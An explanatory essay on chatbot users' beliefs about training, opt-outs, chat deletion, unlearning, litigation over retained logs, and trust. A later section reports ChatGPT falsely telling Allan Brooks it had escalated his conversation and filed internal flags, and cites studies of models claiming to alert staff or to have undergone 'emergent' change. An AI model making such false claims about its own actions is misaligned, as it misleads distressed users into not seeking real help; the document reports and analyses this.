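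Few participants had used the opt-out on a real chatbot. Only 61 (28.9%) had known that they could opt out of training, and 15 (7.1%) had done so. At least three-quarters of those who knew about the opt-out had therefore not used it. People who used several chatbots, or used them for work, were more likely to have opted out, but 15 cases are too few to estimate how much more likely.

Deleting chats was the most common of the eight precautions Malki and colleagues asked about. Sixty-six people (31.3%) had done it, and 57 (27%) had removed sensitive details from what they typed. The typical participant had taken one or two of the eight.

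### How many people know that companies train on chats

In the UK survey, 75.8% of participants had already considered that a company might train its models on users' chats. DuckDuckGo's *Survey*, which the search company ran in June 2026 with 1,944 American adults, seems to conflict with this. It found that 53% didn't know, or weren't sure, that most chatbots train on conversations by default.

The two surveys asked different people different things. Everyone in the UK sample used a chatbot at least monthly, and about 70% had a degree. DuckDuckGo's sample included people who don't use chatbots at all. It didn't publish separate figures on this question for users and non-users, but a simple example shows how much the mixture could matter. If 60% of the respondents used chatbots, and 65% of those users and 20% of the non-users knew about training, the overall share who knew would be

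$$0.6\times0.65+0.4\times0.2=0.47$$

which is DuckDuckGo's result. Chatbot users in the two countries could then be fairly similar.

The UK question was also much easier to say yes to. It asked whether people had ever thought about a scenario in which a company trains on a user's chat history. Someone who had wondered about this once and concluded that companies would ask permission first would count as aware, despite being wrong about the default. DuckDuckGo's question apparently required knowing what most companies do, and people who weren't sure counted as not knowing. The company's article gives the 53% figure once for training "by default" and once for training in general, so it isn't clear which fact respondents lacked.

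DuckDuckGo also has a commercial interest in the result. The same article promotes Duck.ai, its service for chatting anonymously with other companies' models. This doesn't make the 53% wrong, and the company describes its method, but it chose what to ask and publish. The results are unweighted, although quotas matched the sample to the US population by age, gender and region.

People can know that companies train on chats without knowing that they can opt out. In the UK, 160 participants had thought about training, while 61 knew about the opt-out. So at least 99 people, nearly half the sample, had thought about training but didn't know they could opt out.

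### What each control removes

An opt-out usually covers only new chats, except those the user rates, and it doesn't change existing models. *Position* (2025), a paper that argues for a broader view of privacy in language models, notes that users of xAI's chatbot Grok can turn off training in the settings but can't remove data from models already trained on it.

Deleting a chat removes the stored copy, which can take OpenAI up to 30 days. Only 2.8% of the UK participants answered "within weeks", the option closest to that period. Malki and colleagues suggest that chatbots could move deleted chats to a separate section and label them with the date of permanent deletion and the reason for the delay. Users would then learn how deletion works by using it.

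Opting out and deleting can complement each other. Suppose Bruno's owner has a year of ChatGPT conversations and opts out today. Her new chats stay out of training, but her earlier ones may still be in the log and eligible for the next training set. If she deletes those too, they can't be selected later, unless OpenAI has already made a copy that it no longer links to her account.

| What she does in ChatGPT | The stored chat | Models already trained on it | Later models |
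|---|---|---|---|
| Opts out of training | Stays | No change | New chats stay out, with the exception for ratings |
| Deletes the chat | Goes within 30 days, with exceptions | No change | It stays out if no separate training copy exists |
| Types "delete this" in the chat | Stays, with one more message in it | No change | No change |

The last row comes from *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026), a study of women who asked chatbots about sexual and reproductive health. Some participants assumed that sending a prompt like "Delete" would remove their data. All of them considered privacy a strong reason to delete it, but only a few had used the training settings. The WildChat users who typed "clear" to wipe a chatbot's memory made a similar mistake, though the stakes could be much higher here.

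Someone who finds the delete button may still leave a copy of the information behind. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) shows that in chatbots with long-term memory, a fact stays in the original chat even after the user removes it from "Saved memories" and asks the model to forget it. Deleting the message that contained the fact may not remove it either, because the chatbot's replies may repeat it. If Bruno's owner could delete only her first message, the answer beginning "Poor Bruno!" would still be there. A later message about a park near her home could still give away where she lives. Summaries the service made from the chat are harder to find because they may not use her words.

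Deleting the whole chat solves much of this, but she loses the parts she wanted to keep.

### Why deleting a chat doesn't change the weights

Once a company has trained a model on a chat, the chat's influence is spread across the model's weights, and later training builds on it. Undoing the training step that used the chat wouldn't remove that influence.

A hypothetical model has a single weight, which starts at 0. Each training example moves the weight halfway towards the best value for that example. A chat whose best value is 8 moves the weight from 0 to 4. The next example's best value is 2, so it moves the weight from 4 to 3. Without the chat, the second example would have moved the weight from 0 to 1. The chat's lasting effect is therefore 2, although its own step was 4. Subtracting that step would leave the weight at −1, which is as far from the correct value of 1 as 3 is.

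In this example, we can easily work out the right answer by starting again without the chat. The same method works for a large model, but it means repeating the training, which no company could afford to do every time somebody deleted a chat.

Unlearning aims to get close to that result more cheaply. One common approach continues training the existing model with two goals, by lowering

$$L_{\text{keep}}(\theta)-\lambda\,L_{\text{forget}}(\theta)$$

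The first term is the model's error on material it should still handle well. The second is its error on material it should forget. The minus sign means that training pushes this second error up, and λ sets how strongly. If λ is too small, the model can still produce the text. If it is too large, the model may also get worse at related things, so trying to remove one chat about Bruno could worsen its advice on fussy dogs.

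Checking whether unlearning worked is also difficult. The ideal check compares the model with one that never trained on the chat, but unlearning is meant to avoid the expense of training that second model. A model may also still contain a text it no longer repeats, as ChatGPT's memorised news articles showed.

In their 2025 review, Malki and colleagues are pessimistic about using unlearning on chatbots. They describe the methods' performance on large language models as questionable and say the methods tend to assume that private data is well structured and easy to remove. Conversations don't fit that assumption, since Bruno's owner may have mentioned her illness in a dozen chats without naming it, and her sister may have discussed it in another account. Malki and colleagues also found no widespread industrial use of unlearning for language models. *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns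 of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* likewise calls it nearly impossible to remove a user's data from a trained model without retraining.

A company can delete someone's chats from its databases and leave them out of future training while traces of them remain in the model it already sells. This creates a problem under European data protection law, which in some circumstances gives people a right to have their personal data erased.

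A model trained from scratch doesn't directly inherit the traces that deleted chats left in an older model. If the company also leaves those chats out of the new model's training data, the deletion takes effect for most people when it retires the old model. But to do this, the company has to remove the deleted chats from its saved datasets, which is hard if it stripped out the account details to protect users' privacy.

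### How a lawsuit overrode the delete button

For several months in 2025, OpenAI had to keep ChatGPT conversations that its users had deleted. The New York Times had sued the company in December 2023 for training on Times articles without permission. In May 2025 a judge ordered OpenAI to keep its chat logs so that the newspaper could look for evidence of copyright infringement, according to Engadget's *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data*. The order covered ordinary ChatGPT accounts, temporary chats and the API.

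A user who deleted a chat that summer would have seen it disappear from her history as usual, with no sign there that a copy remained. The order required OpenAI to "preserve and segregate" these logs, which meant storing them separately for the lawsuit. It did not itself permit the company to train on them.

OpenAI fought the order. Willison argued at the time that its opposition was evidence against the common belief that the company trains on everything users type, whatever it promises them. It is some evidence, but OpenAI had other reasons to object. For example, Willison thought paying API customers might leave for competitors whose retention policies a court hadn't overridden.

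The two sides then agreed to end the arrangement. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), which the judge signed on 9 October, ended the duty to keep newly deleted chats as of 26 September. According to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025), OpenAI would still preserve the data it had already stored, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK, and would keep saving the output of certain accounts the parties had agreed on. So if an American and a Briton had each deleted a chat in July 2025, OpenAI still had to keep the American's that October but not the Briton's.

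OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) says the newspaper was still demanding the data from April to September 2025.

The court has also ordered OpenAI to hand over chats that users had not deleted. In November 2025 the company was resisting a demand for 20 million conversations, a random sample from December 2022 to November 2024 that excluded business and API customers (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs*, 2025). In January 2026 a judge ruled that OpenAI must produce them in anonymised form (Berg, *OpenAI Told To Produce 20M ChatGPT Logs In Copyright Case*, 2026).

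Any particular chat is very unlikely to be in the sample, but heavy users have many chats. If OpenAI had 50 billion conversations from those two years, each would have a 1 in 2,500 chance of being selected. Someone with 1,000 chats would have about a 33% chance that at least one was in the sample. A user who had deleted her chats well before the lawyers asked for them would presumably have had none in the sample.

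In March 2026 the judge ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). These logs date from before the company added a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected books and articles.

That July, the news organisations asked the judge to punish OpenAI for, among other things, deleting ChatGPT logs, as Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports. A user who deletes a chat wants the company to destroy its copy, but that copy may be evidence in a lawsuit against the company. OpenAI replied in August that the plaintiffs were trying to "rewrite history", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026). By 2 November the main copyright question was awaiting a ruling, according to Rijo's (2026) *OpenAI quotes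 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*.

Few users would have seen any of this coming. In DuckDuckGo's survey, only 25% of respondents knew that law enforcement can subpoena AI chats.

### How sensitive people think their chats are

In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025) surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users, 82% of whom rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive. They considered these conversations more sensitive than emails or social media posts, less sensitive than texts and phone calls, and about as sensitive as their browsing history.

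They also doubted that their chats were private. Their average agreement that the chats would stay private was 40 on a scale from 0 (strong disagreement) to 100 (strong agreement). Yet 47% had discussed health or wellness with ChatGPT, 35% their personal finances, 27% their mental health and 13% legal matters.

Tran and colleagues asked what people would give a chatbot access to in exchange for more personalised answers, or for a subscription worth $200 a month:

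| Type of data | Willingness, for personalised answers | Willingness, for the subscription |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot history | 62.9 | 61.1 |
| Search history | 34.9 | 36.8 |
| Data and apps on their device | 21.4 | 26.7 |
| Email | 16.6 | 24.7 |

Chat history is the only item that scored above the neutral 50, even though people rated their chats as more sensitive than their emails. A chatbot company already has the chats, so agreeing to share them with the chatbot reveals little new. Sharing an inbox would also expose everyone who had written to it.

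In the experiment, each participant judged 30 short scenarios in which somebody received that participant's ChatGPT conversations. Tran and colleagues randomly varied seven details, including who received the chats, for what purpose, and whether the user had agreed. On average, participants rated the scenarios 37.6 out of 100 for appropriateness.

Naming AI training as the purpose, rather than "improving user experience with AI", made no detectable difference to the appropriateness score. The estimated effect was a drop of 0.4 points, but the true effect could plausibly lie anywhere from 2.7 points lower to 1.9 points higher. Whether the recipient was a hospital, a technology company or a government agency made no detectable difference either. Procedural details did affect scores, which fell by 4.2 points if nobody had told the user about the data collection, compared with asking for consent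 in advance, and by 2 points if the chats still contained identifying information. Telling users without asking for consent scored about as well as asking.

This suggests that people don't find training especially objectionable, but the study didn't directly test ordinary chatbot training. Its scenarios involved sharing chats with another organisation, whereas OpenAI trains on chats it already holds. "Improving user experience with AI" also sounds much like how companies usually describe training. And by the thirtieth paragraph, participants may have stopped noticing most of the seven changing details, which would make every effect look smaller.

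### Does knowing about training change what people disclose?

The UK survey shows little sign that knowing about training makes people much more careful. Three-quarters of participants had thought about training before, but 73.9% were not concerned or only slightly concerned about it, the lowest level of worry for any of the ten scenarios they considered. In contrast, 63% were quite or very concerned about hackers leaking a chat database. 79% were at least slightly willing to tell a chatbot about their health and medical history if it was relevant to the task, while 93% wouldn't share their bank details at all.

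Malki and colleagues think participants understood "training" loosely, as using data to improve an app, and didn't realise that a model might memorise what they wrote. The survey partly supports this, because people worried more when a scenario described the consequence. 9% were quite or very concerned about training, but 30% were about information staying in a model after deletion. Someone can therefore know that companies train on chats without knowing about memorisation, which might make them share less if they did. When researchers explained memorisation in the 2023 interviews, a few people said they might share less, but most stayed calm.

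DuckDuckGo found that 58% of people were uncomfortable with companies using their conversations for training, once they knew about it. It also found that 32% of AI users, and 43% of parents who used AI, had told a chatbot something they had kept from people they trusted, such as a close friend, parent or doctor. The company didn't report whether people who knew about training had confided less, which would be the most helpful comparison.

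Convenience matters to some people. One UK participant who worked hard to leave out personal information complained that the answers were "too generic", and another said that using a chatbot meant giving up privacy. Some requests are also hard to make without giving details about someone, such as asking for help with a difficult email to a landlord.

In *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement*, Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 354 Americans who used chatbots for emotional support at least monthly. Fifty-nine of them (16.7%) thought that no privacy control could really protect them. One compared the situation to leaving Facebook: "I can't make them delete their copy." In the UK survey, 14 of the 151 people who gave usable written answers expressed cynicism or distrust. Some people who felt resigned or distrustful shared freely because their data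 was already "all over the Internet", while others became more careful because they didn't expect a company to protect them.

The simplest explanation for why so few people opt out of training is that most don't know they can. Of the 211 UK participants, 150 didn't know the setting existed. If they had known, and had opted out at the same rate as those who did, about 52 people would have opted out instead of 15. That estimate is probably too high, because people who find a privacy setting for themselves tend to care more about privacy. Even at that rate, three-quarters of the sample would have stayed opted in, which fits with how little training worried them. Convenience and resignation don't easily explain the low numbers, since opting out doesn't make the answers worse.

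Kwesi and colleagues' results suggest that offering an opt-out doesn't reassure people much either. Each participant imagined a chatbot with one of nine privacy controls at a time and rated how protected it would make them feel. The training opt-out was rated lowest, with odds of a higher rating a quarter of those for a button that deletes conversations. Because this compares the opt-out with deletion, it doesn't mean people would feel safer without an opt-out. Some participants' written answers show that they hadn't thought about training until they saw the control. One wasn't sure whether it "trains only my chatbot or everyone's chatbot". The same uncertainty could distort people's ratings of answers.

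Their preference for deletion makes sense given what they feared. Several worried about a partner or relative picking up their phone and reading their chats, which an opt-out doesn't prevent. If someone mainly fears that a model will repeat her words to a stranger, opting out before she types anything protects her better than deleting the chat a year later. People who believe that deleting a chat also removes it from the model have no reason to see this difference. They may even disclose more because they assume they can undo it later. Kwesi and colleagues cite earlier research on this "control paradox", in which giving people more control over their data leads them to take more risks with it. None of these surveys tested whether that happens with chatbots. Researchers could test it by telling a random half of a group what deletion leaves behind, then counting the personal details each half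 typed.

People who decide to hold back may not know what to leave out. Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond PII*, showed 240 Americans short texts from which a language model could infer something about the writer, such as age, job or location. Participants did only slightly better than chance at spotting what a model could infer. They also tried to rewrite each text to hide the detail, and succeeded 28% of the time. The texts were artificial online comments, so real chats might be easier or harder to disguise. Most participants paraphrased, which worked worst, because a reworded mention of a local landmark still points to the same town. Replacing specifics with something more general worked better.

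## How beliefs about learning affect trust

Someone can trust a chatbot's answers without trusting the company that runs it. The baker might follow ChatGPT's advice on how long to prove her dough, yet never type in her own recipe because she doesn't trust OpenAI with it. Another user might trust OpenAI to respect his privacy settings but check every answer. The same belief about learning can affect these two kinds of trust differently:

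| Belief | Trust in the answers | Trust in the company |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot learns from everyone at once | Higher if people think other users have corrected it, lower if they think strangers can teach it nonsense | Lower, because private details could reach other people the same day |
| The chatbot never learns from users | Lower, because nobody's corrections would improve it | Higher, because the company seems to have no use for their chats |
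| The company trains later models on users' words | Higher or lower, depending on what people think of other users' chats as a source | Lower, especially if nobody asked them first |
| The company learns only whether users were satisfied | Higher if people think users reward good answers, lower if they think users reward flattery | Higher, because the words themselves seem to go nowhere |
| The chatbot remembers them | Higher for advice about their own lives | Higher if they chose this, lower if it takes them by surprise |

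These effects are plausible, but researchers have tested few of them. Most of the evidence comes from surveys and interviews, which can show that a belief is correlated with trust but not that one causes the other.

*What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (2025), a survey of university students, found that students who better understood how language models work tended to trust ChatGPT less, while more frequent users trusted it more. Learning how ChatGPT works may have made some students warier, but wary students may also have been more likely to look into it. Similarly, people may use ChatGPT more because they already trust it. The students rated their overall trust from 1 to 5, so a low score could reflect doubts about the answers, OpenAI or both.

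### Why people worried about Gemini but not ChatGPT

*Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of trust in the companies. In it, 21 American adults used an invented identity to start booking a New York hotel with both Gemini and ChatGPT. Gemini searched Google's own hotel service, while ChatGPT used a plugin from the travel company Expedia. Participants then drew where they thought the information went.

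The researchers identified four mental models, which differ mainly in the role of the chatbot's parent company:

| Model | What participants thought the chatbot did | Whether trust in the parent company carried over | People who held it for Gemini | People who held it for ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key player | Made the booking itself, exchanging data with the parent company | No | 4 | 0 |
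| Medium | Passed the details to the parent company, which arranged the booking | Yes, although they saw the two as separate | 4 | 0 |
| Representation | Acted as the parent company, since the two were the same thing | Yes | 4 | 0 |
| Agent | Sent the details straight to the booking service | They left the parent company out | 9 | 21 |

One man with the key-player model thought Google had stricter data rules than Gemini and might keep his details in a safer database. One person with the representation model refused to give Gemini payment details because of Google's privacy record, while another wasn't very concerned, "because Gemini is Google" and she already knew the company.

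Twenty of the 21 participants had privacy concerns about Gemini, but 16 had none about ChatGPT. Wang and colleagues link this difference to participants' simpler picture of ChatGPT. In ChatGPT, participants noticed Expedia's icon, recognised the company and felt they could follow their data. They found it harder to tell what happened inside Google's services because those were so closely integrated.

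The study's data suggest that this isn't the whole explanation. Nine participants held the agent model for both chatbots, yet eight of them worried about Gemini and only three about ChatGPT, so the model they held can't explain the difference. Google's reputation may have mattered more, or people may have been used to Expedia. The tasks also ended differently, with ChatGPT sending people to Expedia to finish the booking. Six participants thought ChatGPT needed no privacy notice because it hadn't asked them for sensitive information.

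The participants had little reason to be so relaxed about ChatGPT. OpenAI receives whatever people type before the Expedia plugin does, and both OpenAI and Google train on personal chats by default. Participants couldn't easily have found this out, because every company relied on multiple documents in addition to its main privacy policy, according to King's study of six companies, *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025).

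They had one good reason to worry more about Gemini, since King's team found Google, but not OpenAI, combining chats with data from its other products. But that doesn't make OpenAI any less likely to use a chat for training. Wang and colleagues consider all four models incomplete or inaccurate.

### When a chatbot promises to remember

After the baker corrects a label, the chatbot might reply, "Thanks, I'll remember that." This is true if a memory feature saves the correction. Otherwise, it is true only within the current chat. If the chatbot adds that it has learned from the mistake and won't repeat it with anyone else, that is false for every major general chatbot. The baker can't tell from the wording which claim to believe.

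Even a promise that is often true may tell her very little. Suppose the service saves 60% of her corrections, and the chatbot promises to remember 90% of the ones it saves and 80% of the ones it doesn't. After a promise, the chance that the service saved the correction is

$$\frac{0.6\times0.9}{0.6\times0.9+0.4\times0.8}\approx0.63$$

so the promise has raised it by only three percentage points. Looking at the list of saved memories would tell her much more.

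A service can also save things without promising to. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026), a study of ChatGPT's memory, found that the system had far more control than its users over when memory was updated. Someone who believes ChatGPT saves only what they ask it to save will therefore underestimate how much it has stored about them.

In the interviews for *Chatting with Confidants or Corporations?* (2026), feeling that a companion chatbot remembered them led people to share more over time. Some worried that the company would erase those memories, deliberately or by mistake, so they could feel close to the companion while distrusting the company. Participants also believed that sharing vulnerable information could help the platform produce better companions. The woman who kept her short stories from ChatGPT had a similar belief about training, but it made her share less. Because the interviews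 rely on people's explanations of their own behaviour, they can't show how much the same people would have shared with a companion that forgot everything.

### What ChatGPT told Allan Brooks

A false promise can do more harm when someone is asking for help. Allan Brooks, a small-business owner in Canada, spent 300 hours in a conversation with ChatGPT that convinced him he had discovered a mathematical formula with limitless potential. In *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, Nolan (2025) reports that he was increasingly paranoid for about three weeks before Google's Gemini helped him let go of the belief.

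Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, read the whole conversation and published an analysis in October 2025. According to Futurism, Brooks wanted to report the problem so that OpenAI could fix ChatGPT for other users. Adler's analysis describes how, when Brooks tried, ChatGPT replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally right now for review by OpenAI". It later wrote that "multiple critical flags have been submitted from within this session". Neither statement was true. When Brooks asked for proof, ChatGPT replied, also falsely, that the conversation had automatically triggered an internal flag.

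Adler had worked at OpenAI for four years and understood that ChatGPT couldn't do what it claimed. Even so, he found its claims so convincing that he asked the company whether it had added the ability, which it had not.

The claims were believable partly because OpenAI does similar things, such as reviewing chats that suggest a risk of violence. According to Adler, the company had classifiers, programs that sort messages into categories, which could detect that ChatGPT was validating Brooks too much. But they weren't connected to the rest of the company's safety process, and ChatGPT could not file a report itself.

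Brooks also wrote to OpenAI's support staff several times about the harm to his mental health. Nolan reports that the replies were mostly generic or misdirected, and included advice on personalisation settings. Adler thinks people know that chatbots make mistakes but still hope that humans are watching for the worst cases. Brooks had reason to lose trust in both the answers and the company.

OpenAI told Nolan that the conversation involved an earlier version of ChatGPT, and that the company had since improved how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. The improvements it listed didn't include preventing false claims about reporting.

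The problem extends beyond Brooks's case. *Protective Capacity Hallucination* (2026) examines models that claim to have notified staff or escalated an incident when they have no tools to do so. A user who believes that help is coming may not call anyone else. The paper suggests that some of these claims come from patterns the models learned from real systems that can alert someone. It also warns that the problem may grow as developers make assistants more proactive and empathetic, unless developers also teach the assistants what they can't do.

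Brooks's request for proof failed because the proof came from the same chatbot. Someone in his position needs evidence from outside the conversation, such as a staff reply that refers to details of the report.

### Users who thought they had changed the model

In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. They sorted the messages into 28 categories, but had none for users who believed they had trained or changed the model. Some of the cases come close to this belief. One person came to believe that the chatbot was building a special new AI system for them. Others invented rituals and coded messages to carry the memory of "their" chatbot from one session to the next.

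Another user asked for a message that would preserve the chatbot's personality, then pasted it into many conversations and kept revising it. The chatbot claimed that the message had caused "emergent behavior". A simpler explanation is that each new chat had the message in its context window, which gave the model the same character to play. To the user, this would look much like a lasting change to the model. A new chat without the message, and with memory off, would be a fairer test of whether the model had changed.

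Inconsistent statements can also wear down trust. One user in the logs complained to a chatbot that it had contradicted itself about what it could access ("sometimes you tell me you do, sometimes you tell me you don't") and no longer knew what to believe.

It is hard to say how often the chatbots misdescribed themselves. Moore and colleagues used a language model to label the messages, and it flagged 83,342 as misrepresenting the chatbot's abilities. But when people checked 20 messages, 14 of which the model had flagged, most raters agreed with only five of the flags. If that rate held throughout, the true total would be about 30,000, but 14 messages are too few for a reliable estimate. The category also covers much more than learning and memory, including promises to keep information private and role-play in which a chatbot describes physical acts. The 19 people came forward because they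 had been harmed, so their chats aren't typical.

No one seems to have published a test of how accurately chatbots answer questions about their own data practices. "Will OpenAI train on this chat?" is a particularly hard question for ChatGPT because the answer depends on the user's account and settings, which the model has no access to unless the service adds them to the context window. Researchers could ask the question from accounts with different settings and compare the replies with OpenAI's help pages.

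### An experiment on memory

Few experiments have tested whether beliefs about learning cause changes in trust. Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel (2025) came closest in *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions*. They randomly assigned 127 Americans to one of two chatbots. One introduced itself as a friendly stranger that wouldn't remember the conversation, and the other as a companion that would. Each person had two short chats about a day apart, one about loneliness and relationships and the other about hobbies.

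When the chat about loneliness came first, people felt more comfortable opening up to the stranger (5.96 out of 7) than to the companion (5.20). When the chat about hobbies came first, comfort did not clearly differ, but people were keener to continue with the companion (5.24 after the second chat, compared with 4.27 for the stranger). One possible explanation is that people want a chatbot to forget them until they have got to know it.

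Participants were assigned at random, so the introductions probably caused these differences, but this doesn't show that beliefs about memory did. The stranger also said that forgetting would help it avoid judging people, and the companion displayed the previous chat on screen. Cox and colleagues compared six outcomes in several ways, so chance could have produced some of the results. They measured comfort, honesty and enjoyment, which are related to trust, but people can feel comfortable with a chatbot and still doubt its advice.

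The researchers logged all messages but didn't read them, including those sent to the stranger chatbot that "won't remember". Anyone who felt safer because the chatbot would forget was overlooking the fact that their messages were still logged.

*The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity* (2025) hypothesizes that people who never see how much a model's replies vary may treat it as more human and misjudge how far to trust its answers. The students who tried Copilot might have been prone to this mistake, since they commonly expected the same question to get the same answer.

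Neither experiment explained training to people, so it remains unclear whether such an explanation would change their trust.

### Does knowing more lower trust?

The student survey fits the view that accurate knowledge lowers trust, and there are good reasons to expect this. A user who thought her corrections improved ChatGPT for everyone may trust its answers less when she learns otherwise. A user who assumed that nobody read her chats may trust OpenAI less when she learns that its contractors may read them. Correct knowledge can also go out of date, as it did for some users when Anthropic began training on Claude chats by default in 2025.

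The effect of explaining training on users' trust should depend on what they believed before. Someone who thinks ChatGPT could give their address to a stranger later the same day would probably be reassured by an accurate account of training. If a survey also included people who had assumed their chats were private, an explanation could raise trust in the first group and lower it in the second, leaving the average unchanged.

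Users who trust a chatbot less can also be judging its reliability more accurately. Suppose the baker asks 50 questions about baking, which the chatbot answers correctly 95% of the time, and 50 about small local suppliers, which it gets right half the time. If she trusts every answer, she will act on about 27 wrong ones. If she knows that models are less reliable on obscure subjects, she may check all the answers about suppliers and act on only two or three wrong ones. She would then trust half as many answers and might appear less trusting in a survey, but the answers she trusted would be right 95% of the time instead of 72.5%.

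An experiment on explanations should measure how well founded people's trust is, as well as average trust. An explanation that made people doubt everything equally would lower trust without making it better founded. Researchers could show people a mix of correct and incorrect answers and test whether reading an explanation made them better at telling which to accept. To study trust in the company, they could ask people what would happen to a chat under particular settings and compare their replies with the policy.

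Knowledge may also help people work out where to check. Adler half believed ChatGPT's claims, but he knew enough to find them odd, and he got a clear answer when he asked OpenAI. Brooks also wrote to OpenAI but didn't get a clear answer.
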